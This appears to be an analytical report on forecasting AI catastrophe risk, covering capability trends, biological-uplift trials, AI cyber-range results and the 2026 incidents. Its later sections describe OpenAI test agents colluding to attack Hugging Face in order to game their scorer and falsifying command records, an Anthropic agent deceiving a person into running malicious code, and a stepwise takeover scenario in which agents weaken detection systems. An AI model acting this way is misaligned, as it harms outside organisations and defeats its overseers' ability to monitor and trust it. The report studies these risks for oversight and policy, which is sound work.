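Some people drew far stronger conclusions. Mother Jones quotes Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, as seeing a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. It calls this view an outlier even among people who worry about such risks. METR's finding supports that forecast only when combined with separate evidence about who or what would cause the disaster and why defences would fail. Zvi Mowshowitz, who is very pessimistic about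 AI, changed his mind only slightly after the report, because he had already expected rapid acceleration.

### Whether the trends can be foreseen

A broad index tends to rise smoothly because it averages many abilities, but a single ability can appear suddenly. Sometimes the jump comes from the way the test is scored. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model has to get all of them right. If its reliability on each step rises from 80% to 90%, its chance of completing the task rises from 11% to 35%. At 99% reliability, the chance is 90%. Someone who measured only completed tasks would see a sudden jump, even though reliability on each step had improved steadily.

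Other jumps reflect a real change inside the model. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict one such jump, in a language model's ability to continue a pattern by finding where it occurred earlier in the text. Researchers already knew that before this ability forms, part of the network starts to connect each word with the one before it. Howe trained 30 small models that differed only in their random starting conditions, and measured when this precursor and the ability appeared in each.

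The precursor appeared a median of 975 training steps before the ability, about 15% of the training run. The 30 models gained the ability in almost exactly the same order as they developed the precursor. A model's average error on its training text predicted this order equally well, but with only 50 steps of warning.

Howe also trained models that could not gain the ability, the equivalent of years without a catastrophe. At first the precursor gave no false alarms. He then designed an artificial language in which connecting neighbouring words was useful for another reason, and the precursor gave a false alarm in all ten models that could not gain the ability. Combining it with an early trace of the ability in the model's behaviour removed the false alarms. In two tests on new models, with the prediction rule fixed beforehand, the ability appeared within the predicted interval in 19 of 20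 cases. The rule would have failed when Howe changed how fast the models learned, so he replaced it with one based on proportions, which was right in all five cases of a further test.

This study tests a warning sign better than most studies of earthquakes or ecological collapse do, but it is a preprint by one author about one harmless ability in very small models. Howe says it does not show that the method would work on the largest systems. Nobody knows the precursors of most dangerous abilities, and a company that trains its largest model only once has no similar models to compare it with.

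Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which subject experts and superforecasters, people with a record of highly accurate forecasts, estimated short-term developments and the risk of catastrophes by 2100. The institute checked the short-term forecasts in 2025 and found that both groups had underestimated progress on AI tests, superforecasters more than experts. Sarma and colleagues also report that, between two expert surveys a year apart, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047.

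The institute found no clear relation between accuracy on the short-term questions and concern about long-term risk. This is possible because two people can agree about next year's test scores but disagree about whether anyone would misuse the ability being tested or whether defences would hold. Forecasters who thought the risk was low because they expected slow progress should now raise their estimates, but those who expected rapid progress and good defences have much less reason to.

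### The "normal technology" objection

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that trends in AI capability are a poor guide to AI's effects. In their view, a technology changes the world only as fast as people and organisations learn to use it, and they adopt it most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Electric motors took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. If AI spreads this way, societies will have time to notice problems and strengthen their defences.

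The best recent evidence for part of this view comes from Naam's analysis of data that OpenAI and Google published on how well their models do real research tasks. Google's models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that would take a person about nine minutes. For OpenAI's models, the figure was 16 minutes, after Naam adjusted for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on the ECI and METR's tests were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam finds that this gap widened between June and October 2026, because performance on OpenAI's real tasks improved far more slowly than the curves implied.

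Part of the gap comes from differences in how tasks are timed. METR times people who are new to a project, and by one estimate an expert who knows the field can be up to ten times as fast. Allowing for that would shrink the gap to three or four times. The slower growth is harder to explain away, although researchers may be giving models more difficult work as they improve. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review he was not surprised by the models' weakness on open-ended tasks in METR's November update.

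These findings are a strong reason not to predict rapid changes in the whole economy from test scores, but they are less reassuring about catastrophes. An attacker doesn't need most organisations to adopt AI and may not need it to be reliable. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success and failures don't hinder later attempts, 20 independent attempts have an 88% chance of at least one success. Slow adoption can also hold back defenders, who have to protect old systems while attackers choose the newest tools. Reliability matters a great deal, however, in a plan where one early mistake would alert the police or ruin months of work.

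AI companies can adopt a new model very quickly by using it in their own research before they release it. Naam's figures suggest that such models still cannot replace researchers, but METR's doubling does not require them to. Anthropic's staff told METR that they used AI mainly as an assistant. Used this way, it could speed up research by completing thousands of short tasks while people decide what to do next. A company could therefore do research much faster with models that still often fail at hour-long tasks.

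## Biological capability as a warning sign

In biology, forecasters named an AI capability as a warning sign before any model was known to have it, and a model then reached it. This is the clearest such case so far. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament described above, published estimates of how much certain AI abilities would raise the risk of a human-caused epidemic. AI had reached one of these abilities within months of the survey, so we can ask whether estimates of the danger rose as much as forecasters had said they should.

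### The forecasts of 2025

The ability was scoring high on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the nonprofit SecureBio developed. It has 322 questions about why virology experiments fail and how to fix them. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, about three dozen leading experts took parts of the test and scored 22% on average.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again, assuming that AI had reached various capabilities by early 2026. The median expert's estimate was 0.3% at first, and 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Superforecasters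 gave similar answers.

The experts' estimates imply a likelihood ratio of about 5 for this sign, close to the 6 that Greenwood and colleagues' figures imply for overheated business credit. However, the experts had to rely on judgement alone, whereas Greenwood and colleagues could count real crises. An annual risk of 0.3% gives about a 3% chance of at least one such epidemic in a decade, and an annual risk of 1.5% gives about a 14% chance.

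The two estimates are consistent only if the experts thought AI was unlikely to reach the threshold by early 2026. Let p be the chance that it would, and r the risk of an epidemic if it did not. Then:

0.3% = p × 1.5% + (1 − p) × r

Since r can't be negative, p can be at most 20%. If p was 10%, r was about 0.17%. Group medians don't have to satisfy this equation exactly, but these plausibly do, because most of the panel expected AI to reach the threshold after 2030.

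OpenAI's o3 model had reached one capability on the Forecasting Research Institute's list by April 2025. According to a post by a METR researcher (METR, 2026), o3 beat 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities. The institute thought that AI had probably also reached a second capability on the list, strong performance on long written questions about biological risk.

The panel also estimated the effect of safeguards in a different scenario, in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The median expert put the yearly risk in that scenario at 1.25%. This fell to 0.4% if companies kept their most advanced models closed and protected them against users who try to get round their restrictions, and if major economies required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the precautions could remove about nine-tenths of the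 extra risk.

### A trial with 153 novices

A test score is only the first of the five steps from capability to catastrophe in the previous section. The second is whether the ability works outside the test. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied part of this question in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* by measuring uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with an AI system than without it.

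Researchers randomly divided 153 people with very little laboratory experience into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading language models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. For eight weeks, participants worked alone on low-risk versions of tasks involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed all three core tasks.

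Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. Chance could easily produce a difference of one person, and the interval is wide enough that models could have either greatly lowered or greatly raised the success rate.

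Other measures were more favourable to the models. People with access to them did better on four of the five individual tasks and got further through most of the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They put the chance of any benefit at about 86%. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

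The trial was weak evidence against a moderate benefit because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A trial like this would find no significant effect about 95% of the time if AI had no effect, 64% of the time if AI doubled the odds, and 27% of the time if it tripled them. Finding no significant effect is therefore about 3.5 times as likely if AI has no effect as if it triples the odds, but only about 1.5 times as likely as if it doubles them.

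The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because the researchers supplied the equipment and materials and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project. It was harder in others, since a real attacker might have more than eight weeks, some training or a newer model. Some participants also made little use of the models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image to ask what had gone wrong. But people who used the models more did no better on the only task where enough people succeeded to make the comparison, and participants with and without access both rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

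### What forecasters expected from the trial

Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the median answers:

| | Success with the internet alone | Success with language models |
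|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the worst predictions, though they knew the most about the work. They may have forgotten how hard it is for a beginner, but there were only 17 of them, so their median could easily have been different.

The forecast of 27% was clearly wrong. If each person with a language model had a 27% chance of success, the chance of four or fewer succeeding would be about one in a million. The evidence against the forecast of how much AI would help is weaker, because the two overall medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is inside the trial's confidence interval. Forecasters badly overestimated what novices could do in eight weeks, with or without AI, and probably overestimated how much AI helped them.

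Parry and colleagues also asked about the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3%. After learning the trial's results, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, and the median fell to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

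The forecasters then imagined a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models. If 25% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without it, the median risk would be 0.7%. If half succeeded, it would be 1.3%.

These answers imply that the forecasters linked only part of the danger to novices. Suppose that a share s of the 0.3% risk rises in proportion to novices' success, and the rest, such as the risk from laboratory accidents or skilled groups, stays the same. If novices become u times as successful, then:

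risk = 0.3% × (1 − s + s × u)

If s is one-third, a fivefold uplift gives a risk of 0.7% and a tenfold uplift gives 1.2%, close to the 1.3% that forecasters gave when they imagined success rising from 5% to 50%. The forecasters may not have reasoned this way, but their answers are at least consistent with one another. They were also more cautious than the first panel, because they expected even a fivefold improvement in practical work to raise the risk by less than the first panel expected from passing a written test.

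### Why the estimate stayed at 0.3%

o3 had passed the VCT threshold at least four months before Parry and colleagues questioned their panel. The first panel's forecasts implied that the risk would then be about 1.5%. The new panel's median was 0.3%, the same as the first panel's estimate before anyone knew that AI had passed. The trial's results cannot explain the lower figure, because the new panel gave it before seeing them.

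The second panel's broader definition of the outcome makes the puzzle slightly harder, because a broader definition should produce a higher estimate. The panel counted an outbreak that did $1 trillion of damage even if it killed fewer than 100,000 people, and the question explicitly included accidents.

A difference between the people on the two panels could explain more. The middle half of the second panel's estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range, so replacing some forecasters with others could move the median a long way. The second panel might have said 0.06% at the start of 2025 and then raised its estimate fivefold, as the first panel said people should. But both panels combined specialists with superforecasters, so there is no obvious reason for the second to have started so much lower.

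The 1.5% estimate may also have been a poor guide to what the forecasters would later believe. Those who expected AI to match the best virologists only after 2030 probably pictured a much more capable system than o3, perhaps one that could guide a beginner through every stage of a project. When o3 passed in 2025 without such abilities, they could reasonably conclude that the test was easier than they had thought. The early pass therefore suggested both that AI was improving faster than expected, which would raise the estimated risk, and that passing the test was a weaker sign of danger, which would lower it.

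Safeguards probably account for some of the difference. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions in 2025. But the first panel's 0.4% also assumed mandatory DNA screening in the major economies, and the United States imposed its new rules on ordering synthetic DNA only in late 2026, when Homeland Security News Wire listed *Science*'s report on them. Open-source tools can also help attackers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites an analysis in which 61.5% of the specialised biological AI tools classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. It also reports that AI systems have beaten experts on tests of evading the screening of DNA orders, which weakens another protection the panel relied on.

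The most convincing explanation is that forecasters doubted whether the VCT measures practical ability. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that instructions for most biological techniques have been available for decades, and that the hard part is carrying them out. Biologists learn to do that through years of practice beside someone more experienced. If she is right, an AI model could answer every question on a written test and still be of limited help to someone alone in a laboratory.

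Even on the VCT, novices get only part of the benefit of a model's knowledge. Hindustan Times reports that recent models scored between 55% and 61% when they took the test alone, while novices using models scored 28%. The 28% is still higher than the experts' average, but novices apparently lost more than half of the models' advantage over a beginner because they asked the wrong questions or did not recognise a good answer.

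Nobody can tell how much each explanation contributed without asking the first panel again, but simple arithmetic suggests how much it is reasonable to doubt the test.

Suppose the risk is 1.5% if a high VCT score reflects practical ability, and 0.17%, the figure worked out above, if it does not. Someone who still put the risk at 0.3% after o3's result would be assuming only a 10% chance that the score reflected practical ability. Before the novice trial, that was probably too low. A forecaster who thought the chance was 25% would have put the risk at about 0.5%.

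### Evidence from 2026

Later studies have found more uplift in computer-based tasks than in laboratory work. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, across eight sets of computer-based biological tasks. Two earlier studies of written plans had found no significant benefit from older models. Chan and colleagues warn against comparing these estimates directly with the laboratory trial, because the studies measured different things.

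A re-analysis of the novice trial makes its result less reassuring. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint project by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, examined participants' conversations with the models. It focused on a task that began with choices people could make entirely on a computer. Of the 60 participants with models who requested materials, the original study had counted 56 as choosing correctly. The re-analysis found that only 29 had used an approach that could work. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, so the success rate among people with a workable approach was 41%, compared with 21% on the original count.

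Bad advice from the models was therefore an important cause of failure, along with a lack of practical skill. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. If better advice had given all 60 people a workable approach and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because the people who avoided the mistakes may also have been more capable, but it is still a good reason not to apply the 2025 result to current models.

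Current models still have trouble with some practical research decisions. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI systems the records from 20 points in real drug discovery and genomics research and asked what the laboratory should do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint often helped, which suggests that they had the relevant knowledge but failed to use it when it was needed. The test was small and run by a company, and a laboratory's actual decision is not always the only good one.

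AI companies set their own thresholds for biological capability, much like Karnofsky's tripwires. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google strengthened their protections because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. This is a weaker claim than saying that the models would help. Results on tests like the VCT influenced all three decisions, so the decisions are not independent warnings.

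In 2026 Anthropic tested whether its Claude Mythos Preview model helped biologists with doctorates write plans. Those using the model scored 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for those using only the internet, but no plan was fully workable. This suggests that AI can help people who already have training, though only with written plans. Developers also continue to report VCT scores. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) places its model among the best on the questions that do not need images, but acknowledges that the test measures knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

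### The measurement that would change estimates most

Another high score on the VCT should now change estimates very little. Models already outperform most experts on it, so forecasters expect new ones to do the same. OpenAI has started to test more routine work. *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks in interpreting raw experimental data, but these still measure what a model can do on a computer.

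A repeat of the novice trial with current models would be much more informative. After seeing the first result, the median forecaster expected 7% of people with AI to succeed in a 2026 repeat, and the middle half of the forecasts fell between 6% and 7.5%. A result of 25% would surprise almost everyone, and the forecasters said it would raise their median risk estimate to 0.7%. The re-analysis gives some reason to think 7% is too low.

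A trial of the same size could easily detect a fivefold uplift but would often miss a doubling. Researchers would need about 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 7% to 14%. According to METR, the first trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. METR thinks finding skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money. The British government has since committed £100 million to a new AI Biosecurity Lab, with up to £200 million more from OpenAI and Anthropic (Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*), so a larger trial is feasible.

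METR wants trials like this every six months, and wants companies to run cheaper tests on each new model in between. This would work for models that a company controls, because the company could tighten the safeguards if a trial revealed a danger. It would work less well for models that anyone can download, since the company cannot withdraw them.

Trials should also include people with some biological training, because a trial limited to novices would not detect how much AI helps them. Suppose that AI raised novices' chance of success from 1% to 5% and trained people's from 20% to 40%. Novices' chance would rise fivefold while trained people's only doubled, but AI would add 20 successes for every 100 trained people who tried and only four for every 100 novices. Which group matters more depends on how many people in each would try. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*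 notes that people who want to carry out such an attack rarely have the expertise and resources for it. If AI mainly helps novices, far more people who have the motive could gain the ability. If it mainly helps trained biologists, fewer people would be involved, but each would start much closer to success.

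## Cyber capability, AI incidents and warning shots

Researchers can test an AI model's ability to attack a computer network more directly than its ability to help someone make a biological virus, because they can build a network and let the model attack it. AI systems have also broken into real organisations without being told to, so researchers can study actual incidents as well as test scores.

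### How fast cyber capability has grown

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most advanced models, measures cyber capability much as METR measures software work. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a set of self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a computer system. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. From each model's results, it calculates the length of task, in expert time, that the model could complete 80% of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes.

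In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months, which is growth of about 5.9 times a year rather than 2.8. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend implied. AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

Leaving out any single model moved the 4.7-month figure only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so it does not depend on any one of them. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a similar estimate from Lyptus Research, which tested models with the help of ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. The agreement is reassuring, but both groups compare models with human working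 times, so they could share some errors.

AISI's tasks are now too easy to measure the best models. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI limits how much text a model can process on each task. Without that limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a task length.

AISI also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to take over from start to finish. One of them, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI thinks would take a human about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, that version succeeded in three of ten attempts and a later version succeeded in six of ten. Two equally good versions would show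 a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time, so this is weak evidence of improvement. But the later version also completed a second range that no model had finished.

### What a simulated network leaves out

These ranges had no active defenders and few defensive tools, and AISI did not penalise models for setting off alerts. The model also started with access to the network. Suppose that a 32-step attack always works on an undefended network, but that defenders have a 5% chance of noticing and stopping it at each step. The attack would succeed only 19% of the time, or 3% if the chance at each step were 10%. Still, someone who could cheaply attack 100 companies at the 19% rate would expect to break into 19 of them.

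In December 2026 AISI published results from a harder range called Zero Energy, a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved it. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168.

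AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Astra's success is therefore a reason to raise estimates of the danger.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the test network had automatic protection on its computers, but no person or AI system responded to the intrusion. AISI had also switched off one important Windows protection and the models' own safeguards, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. But The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI said its results "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling", because the models behaved in ways it had not seen before.

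Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves. This is a sensible reading, since many real companies have weaker security than the simulated company and nobody watching for intruders at night. Haigh also said in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or show that a model could evade a capable security team.

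AISI estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, are four to six months behind the best models, down from six to ten months in 2025. Haigh therefore expects open-weight models with abilities like Astra's during 2027. Their developers won't be able to make users keep the safeguards on, so the fact that AISI switched off the safeguards will be less reassuring then.

### The incidents of 2026

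On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began testing tens of thousands of AI agents on a set of hacking problems. These agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on their own. OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the fullest outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

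OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks. These agents tried to trick the program that scored them, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how that program worked. They had already found a way to produce the right answers, but wrongly believed that the program would check how they had got them.

The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined in because they thought the collective effort to cheat was useful and they tended to help one another. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. About 7% of the records that Wijk and colleagues examined contained false entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. These were small trials, and in every case the investigators saw, the agents said they aimed to fool the automatic scorer, not people.

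Safeguards only partly explain why the harm was limited. Hugging Face contained the intrusion, but OpenAI took several days to realise that its agents were responsible, according to Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026). By then, activity had already dropped sharply because many agents had reached the end of their runs and the attack was not helping them trick the scorer. The near miss was therefore partly due to luck. Agents with a longer-lasting or more destructive aim might have carried on.

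For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI and took no payment. They read more than a thousand full records of what agents did, so their evidence about behaviour is good. But they did not examine OpenAI's plans to prevent a repeat, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so. A commenter on the LessWrong copy criticised OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms".

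Anthropic also disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. According to the Oman Observer's account of that summer's events, an Anthropic agent tried to plant malicious code in open-source software and used invented identities to trick a person into running it. In one respect this is more worrying than the Hugging Face attack, because the agent tried to deceive a human.

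In the autumn, governments reported attacks by people using AI tools. On 25 November, Canada found a breach in its export permit system. WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026) also quotes the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, blaming AI tools for an attack that disrupted the welfare and pensions department. In an earlier attack on the European Commission, hackers reportedly used a freely available AI program that can run most of an attack by itself. Microsoft has since seen groups linked to China and North Korea use the same program, according to Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026).

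Canadian officials said that many of the techniques were well known and that AI mainly made attackers faster. Governments suffered serious cyberattacks long before AI could help, and a government that has been hacked may find it convenient to blame a new technology. These cases are strong evidence that people now use AI to attack governments, but weaker evidence about how much extra damage AI has caused.

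Each event gives different evidence about what AI systems can do, whether they act without permission and how well people contain them:

| Event | Ability | Action without permission | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | Hundreds of agents kept up a joint attack for days | Strong evidence, since agents recognised that it was out of bounds | Isolation failed, and OpenAI was slow to notice |
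| Anthropic's three breaches | Models could break into real organisations | Less clear, since a model may take a real network for part of a test | Faulty tests let models reach real targets |
| Attacks on governments | AI helped people attack faster | None reported | Attackers could get the tools freely |
| Zero Energy | Models could take over a well-protected simulated network | None, since AISI had asked them to | No internet access, but a setup error gave extra access |

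An organisation can fix weak containment and still have a model that acts without permission when it gets the chance. An obedient model can also be dangerous because criminals use it. A count of "AI incidents" that combines these three problems would rise if any of them got worse, without showing which.

### Whether these incidents are warning shots

A warning shot is an AI incident serious and clear enough that people see it as evidence of a larger danger. Whether an incident counts as one therefore depends on how people react as well as on what happened. People may overlook an incident that is good evidence of danger, or be alarmed by one that is frightening but uninformative.

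In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra called the attack "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last. She had expected a few agents to escape separately, but hundreds worked together and tampered with their own records. Axios also used the term in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), and said that AI companies could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments.

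Cotra wrote that the attack felt like "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", compared with the cheating that companies had seen six months earlier. This is a judgement about how serious the behaviour was, not a 50% probability of a takeover. She described a series of further steps:

1. Agents set up a hidden operation inside an AI company.
2. They weaken the systems that are supposed to detect it.
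3. They draw in newer and more capable models.
4. The company hands over more and more of its work until the agents control it.
5. Governments and armies come to depend on these systems, which makes it possible to seize power by force.

She thought agents would probably be able to take step 1 within six months, by about the end of February 2027. The July attack is evidence about that step and, because of the false records, weaker evidence about step 2. If every step had an even chance once the earlier ones had happened, the chance of all five would be about 3%. The true figure could be much lower, or higher if success at one step makes the rest easy.

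Other people see the attack mainly as a badly run test. One commenter on Cotra's post found OpenAI's safety measures "lacking" and asked why the company hadn't used computers with no internet connection. Another thought it might simply be that "the system is trying very hard to complete the task". Later testing supports the point about containment, since AISI ran even its hardest range with the internet off. But companies sell agents for work that requires the internet, so they can't keep them offline once customers are using them.

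Weak containment explains how the agents reached Hugging Face, but not why they joined the attack. Of the 533 agents active on the message board at the time, more than 90% quickly joined. But Wijk and colleagues looked only at agents that had already found the board, usually while looking for a way to cheat. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers were 3.5% of them. The others may have been better behaved, or may never have had the opportunity. To find out, researchers would have to give the same opportunity to agents with ordinary, solvable tasks.

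Jen Easterly, who ran the US government's cybersecurity agency until 2025, wrote in the Oman Observer that the lack of serious harm from recent AI incidents "is precisely why they are easy to dismiss". She compared the incidents with the warnings before 11 September, the Challenger accident, the 2008 financial crisis and Fukushima. All of those warnings preceded disasters, so the comparison can't show how often such warnings are false alarms. Her proposal does not depend on the comparison. She wants company experts and security officials to meet weekly, set out the evidence for and against the most dangerous plausible explanation of recent incidents, and send their assessment to one White House official with the power to act.

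The Hugging Face attack is a warning shot about how agents behave and how badly a leading company can lose track of them. It is much weaker evidence that AI systems are close to seizing power, because the agents were pursuing better scores and did little to hide from people. The attacks on governments are a warning about misuse, which would remain a danger even if every AI system obeyed its user.

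### Whether smaller failures would come first

If smaller failures came before an AI catastrophe, people could wait for them and learn from them. One reason to expect such failures is that AI systems improve gradually and unevenly. A system might be good at breaking into computers but bad at judging whether anyone will notice, so it would try something it could not finish. Companies also replace and retrain models often, so a model with unwanted aims might act before it can succeed because it expects its successor to have different aims.

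However, a system that understood its situation would have a reason to behave well until it could win. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots" in *Will there be warning shots?*, a companion page to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. By superintelligence they mean AI far more capable than people. They expect incidents with weaker systems, but think these will be ambiguous and that a disaster caused by a weaker system may teach people the wrong lesson.

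The disagreement is about how high a system's estimate of its chance of success must be before it tries to escape human control. Suppose that five successive models would have a 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and 90% chance of escaping. If each model in turn tried once, until one succeeded, there would be a 99% chance of at least one failed attempt before any success. If no model tried until its chance was 90%, the chance of a failed attempt before people lost control would be only 10%.

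The more agents there are, the harder it is for all of them to wait. If each of 1,000 agents had an independent 1% chance of acting too early, the chance that none did would be about 1 in 23,000. But copies of one model are not independent, because they have the same training and might all wait for the same reason. Agents that can communicate could also persuade impatient ones to wait.

The two positions give different meanings to a period without incidents. The following figures are invented, and start from a 5% chance that a catastrophe is coming:

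| | Chance of incidents if a catastrophe is coming | Chance of incidents if not | Estimate after incidents | Estimate after no incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller failures come first | 90% | 30% | 14% | 0.7% |
| Dangerous systems hide | 30% | 30% | 5% | 5% |
| Each is equally likely | 60% | 30% | 10% | 3% |

People who expect smaller failures before a catastrophe can be reassured by a period without incidents, but should worry more when incidents occur. People who are sure that dangerous systems hide should not be reassured by such a period, or count incidents as evidence that a catastrophe is coming. Those who think both are possible should adjust their estimate of the risk less in either case. It is inconsistent to treat a lack of incidents as proof of safety but dismiss every incident as a faulty test, or to treat incidents as proof of danger and their absence as proof of concealment.

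The Hugging Face attack better fits the expectation of smaller failures. The agents were ambitious but careless. They discussed their plans in writing that people could later read, and did not seem to try to disguise their reasoning. But they also worked on ways to falsify records, and Cotra thinks they could easily have hidden more if they had been trying to fool human investigators. Warnings may therefore be common for a while and then become rare as systems get better at hiding what they do. A fall in the number of known incidents after 2026 would be good news only if investigators could show that they would still have detected any that occurred.

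### Whether warnings change what people do

The claim that people would simply ignore AI systems' attempts to escape has turned out to be wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in August 2025 that people had met the existing warning signs with "a collective shrug", and predicted that when AI systems tried a little harder to escape, "it won't be news". The attack on Hugging Face was news around the world. OpenAI published its own report and let outsiders examine its records within weeks. It paused some training of its most capable models in August and again in September, and shelved a model it had planned to release in October. American officials also investigated AI companies.

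Yudkowsky and Soares also make the more careful claim that people may respond to a shock too weakly or in the wrong way. Their main example is Covid-19. They think the mere possibility that the virus came from a laboratory should have led governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, but most did not. They also point out that the United States responded to the attacks of 11 September partly by invading Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. In their view, a shock helps only if people have a good plan ready.

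These two examples show that bad responses happen, but they were chosen to make that point, so they can't show how often. The nuclear industry is an example of a better response, since the number of significant precursors at American reactors fell greatly in the decades after Three Mile Island. It also supports the point about preparation, because a regulator with inspectors and legal powers existed before the accident. AI companies still largely decide how much outsiders may see.

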